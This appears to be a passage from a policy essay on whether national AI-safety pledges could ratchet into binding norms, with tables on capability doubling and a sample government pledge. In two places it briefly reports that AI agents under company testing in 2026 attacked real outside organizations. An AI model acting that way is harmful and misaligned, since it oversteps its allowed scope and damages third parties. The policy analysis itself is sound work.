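Under Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third rule, a norm on AI safety would need support from about 64 of the 193 UN members. The New Delhi Declaration had more signatories than that, but it committed them to so little that signing is hardly any evidence of support. Only about a tenth of UN members joined the more specific September call for control of frontier models. Which countries sign may matter more than how many, as with landmines, and neither the United States nor China joined that call.

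The Trump administration has resisted international rules on AI, arguing that heavy restrictions would weaken American leadership, especially against China. Yet in September it arranged for six companies to promise internal controls and outside audits. Qazinform's *Trump and AI leaders sign voluntary AI safety pact* reports that the agreement doesn't specify who would conduct the audits, and that its measures could eventually become law. So the administration seems to accept that outsiders should check AI companies, as long as foreign governments don't control the checks.

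Trump's position also changed within two months. He was reluctant to add guardrails when he met Xi in September, but on 20 November he announced some, saying of the technology that "it may be too super". KJZZ connects the announcement with a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House cyber director. This looks like a response to trouble at home rather than acceptance of an international standard. If the guardrails survived after the outages stopped, or after American officials came to fear that China was catching up, that would be better evidence of a norm.

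### How fast a ratchet would have to turn

A ratchet works only if each new commitment arrives before the last one is out of date. Researchers measure AI progress partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In mid-2026 both the British institute and Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. If that continued, models would improve by this much between rounds of pledges:

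| Time between rounds | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling took a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, as under the Paris Agreement | 15 | 32,768 times | 32 times |
| Two and a half years, as from Vienna to Montreal | 7.5 | About 180 times | About 6 times |
| One year | 3 | 8 times | 2 times |
| Two months | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

A model that could do an hour's work at the start could do about sixteen years of full-time work after fifteen doublings. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the estimates are already uncertain for the longest tasks. But even with one doubling a year, governments that renewed their pledges every five years would be regulating very different systems each time. Two and a half years, which was fast for a treaty, would still be slow for AI.

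Many proposals would apply rules to any model whose training takes more than a set number of computing operations. As developers find more efficient methods, the same model takes fewer operations to train and can fall below the limit. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the figure falls to a third each year. It would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A limit of 10²⁵, the one in the EU's AI Act, would still cover the model after two years but not after three. An unchanged pledge would therefore become shallower even if no government weakened it. Scholefield and colleagues note that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want governments to review such limits at least once a year, and that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest every couple of months.

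Frequent meetings are not enough, however. Governments met at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi at intervals of six months to a year, which is fast by the standards of environmental treaties, but the texts did not become steadily stricter. Without an agreed measure of strictness, nobody could say exactly how far one text fell short of another.

Some of the conditions under which environmental treaties became stricter also exist for AI. Few companies build the most capable models, and the incidents of 2026 may have been a shock like the discovery of the ozone hole. The United States could also use its influence over advanced chips to threaten countries that stay outside an agreement, though so far it has used that influence to stay ahead of China and has not offered access in return for safety commitments. But frontier models, unlike CFCs, have no cheap substitute. A ratchet of successively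 stronger pledges could work for testing and reporting, where governments give up little, but it is much less likely to work for limits on what companies may build.

### Few governments, in competition

Pledges by most governments may matter little, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. The agents that attacked real organizations in 2026 were in tests run by American companies, and a pledge by Finland, for example, could not have stopped them. The United States and China could have the most effect, but they are rivals. A government that believed a short lead in AI would be decisive might expect to escape the later punishment that deters cheating in the tariff model.

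Advocates draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Almost 200 governments have to agree on the rules of the Paris Agreement, but two governments could settle much of the AI problem at a single meeting, and each could respond if the other started racing again. Accidents also give governments their own reasons to act, like the private benefits in Hale's theory. Trump and Burnham both took AI risks more seriously after problems in their own countries.

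The sceptic has a good reply to the point about accidents, which is that the pledge has no effect if an attack on a ministry would have persuaded the prime minister anyway. An incident can also make rivals more suspicious. *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency expects an AI-powered attack on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and considers China the best equipped to carry one out. A government that fears such an attack may mistake an accident for one. That is one reason to have the alert channel, but the same fear may lead either side to doubt the messages it receives.

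A pledge could still matter if it existed before the accident. Ministers who need to act within days are likely to use whatever plan is available, and the pledge could already have produced a shared test or reporting format. This is plausible, but no case from 2026 shows it happening.

More governments may also come to matter. Developers release increasingly capable models that anyone can download, and Narayan argued in his speech that this makes it impossible for a country to isolate itself. If so, an agreement between two governments would solve less of the problem, and testing by many governments would become more useful.

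Pledges could probably change what governments do about testing and warnings, but they probably won't slow AI development. This depends on how governments judge the risks to themselves, so a serious accident could change it.

### What a national pledge would have to contain

Each mechanism needs something different from the text of a pledge:

| Mechanism | What the pledge would need |
|---|---|
| Domestic mobilization | A number and a date that campaigners can check |
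| National law | A duty that a statute can impose |
| Orders to officials | A named minister who has to answer for the result |
| Coordination | Tests and reports in a format that other governments use |
| Learning | Access to models, and published results |
| Norm internalization | A rule that the government also applies to itself |
| Ratchet | A short interval and a fixed way of comparing pledges |

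Here is a draft for an imaginary government that has an AI safety institute but few leading developers of its own. The figures are invented.

> 1. In 2026 our institute tested four of the ten frontier models released here. Existing plans would raise this to six out of ten in 2028. We will raise it to at least nine out of ten.
> 2. A test will count only if the institute has had the model, including a version without safeguards, for at least 20 working days before its release.
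> 3. By 30 June 2027 we will present a bill that gives the institute a legal right to this access and forbids companies to release a frontier model here without granting it.
> 4. We will publish the non-sensitive results of each test within 60 days, in the format the institutes' network has agreed. We will tell the network's other governments about any serious incident within 72 hours.
> 5. Our ministries and armed forces will not use a frontier model that the institute has not tested.
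> 6. The technology minister will report to parliament on these promises every six months.
> 7. We will publish a new pledge every year, with the same measures, and explain any that we have not strengthened. The institute will review every two months which models count as frontier models.

The first promise states the baseline, so anyone can see that the pledge has a depth of three models in ten. The government might claim too low a baseline to make the pledge look more ambitious, so a national audit office should check it. The second makes it harder for the government to shorten the tests in order to reach nine in ten. The fifth would show over time whether officials accept the rule, because sooner or later a ministry will want a model that the institute hasn't finished testing.

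The third promise could fail if companies respond by keeping their models out of the country. Suppose giving the institute access costs a company £20 million in work and delay, and selling the model in the country would earn it £50 million. By the rule for penalty defaults, the company does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance of a ban is at least 0.4. If it would earn only £10 million there, it does better to refuse access even if a ban is certain. But five countries of that size could make the same promise and accept one shared test, so that the company would again have £50 million at stake.

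The draft also leaves out models that companies use only internally. A pledge by the United States or China would need to give testers access as soon as a company starts running a model internally, because the 2026 attacks on outside organizations began in the companies' own tests.
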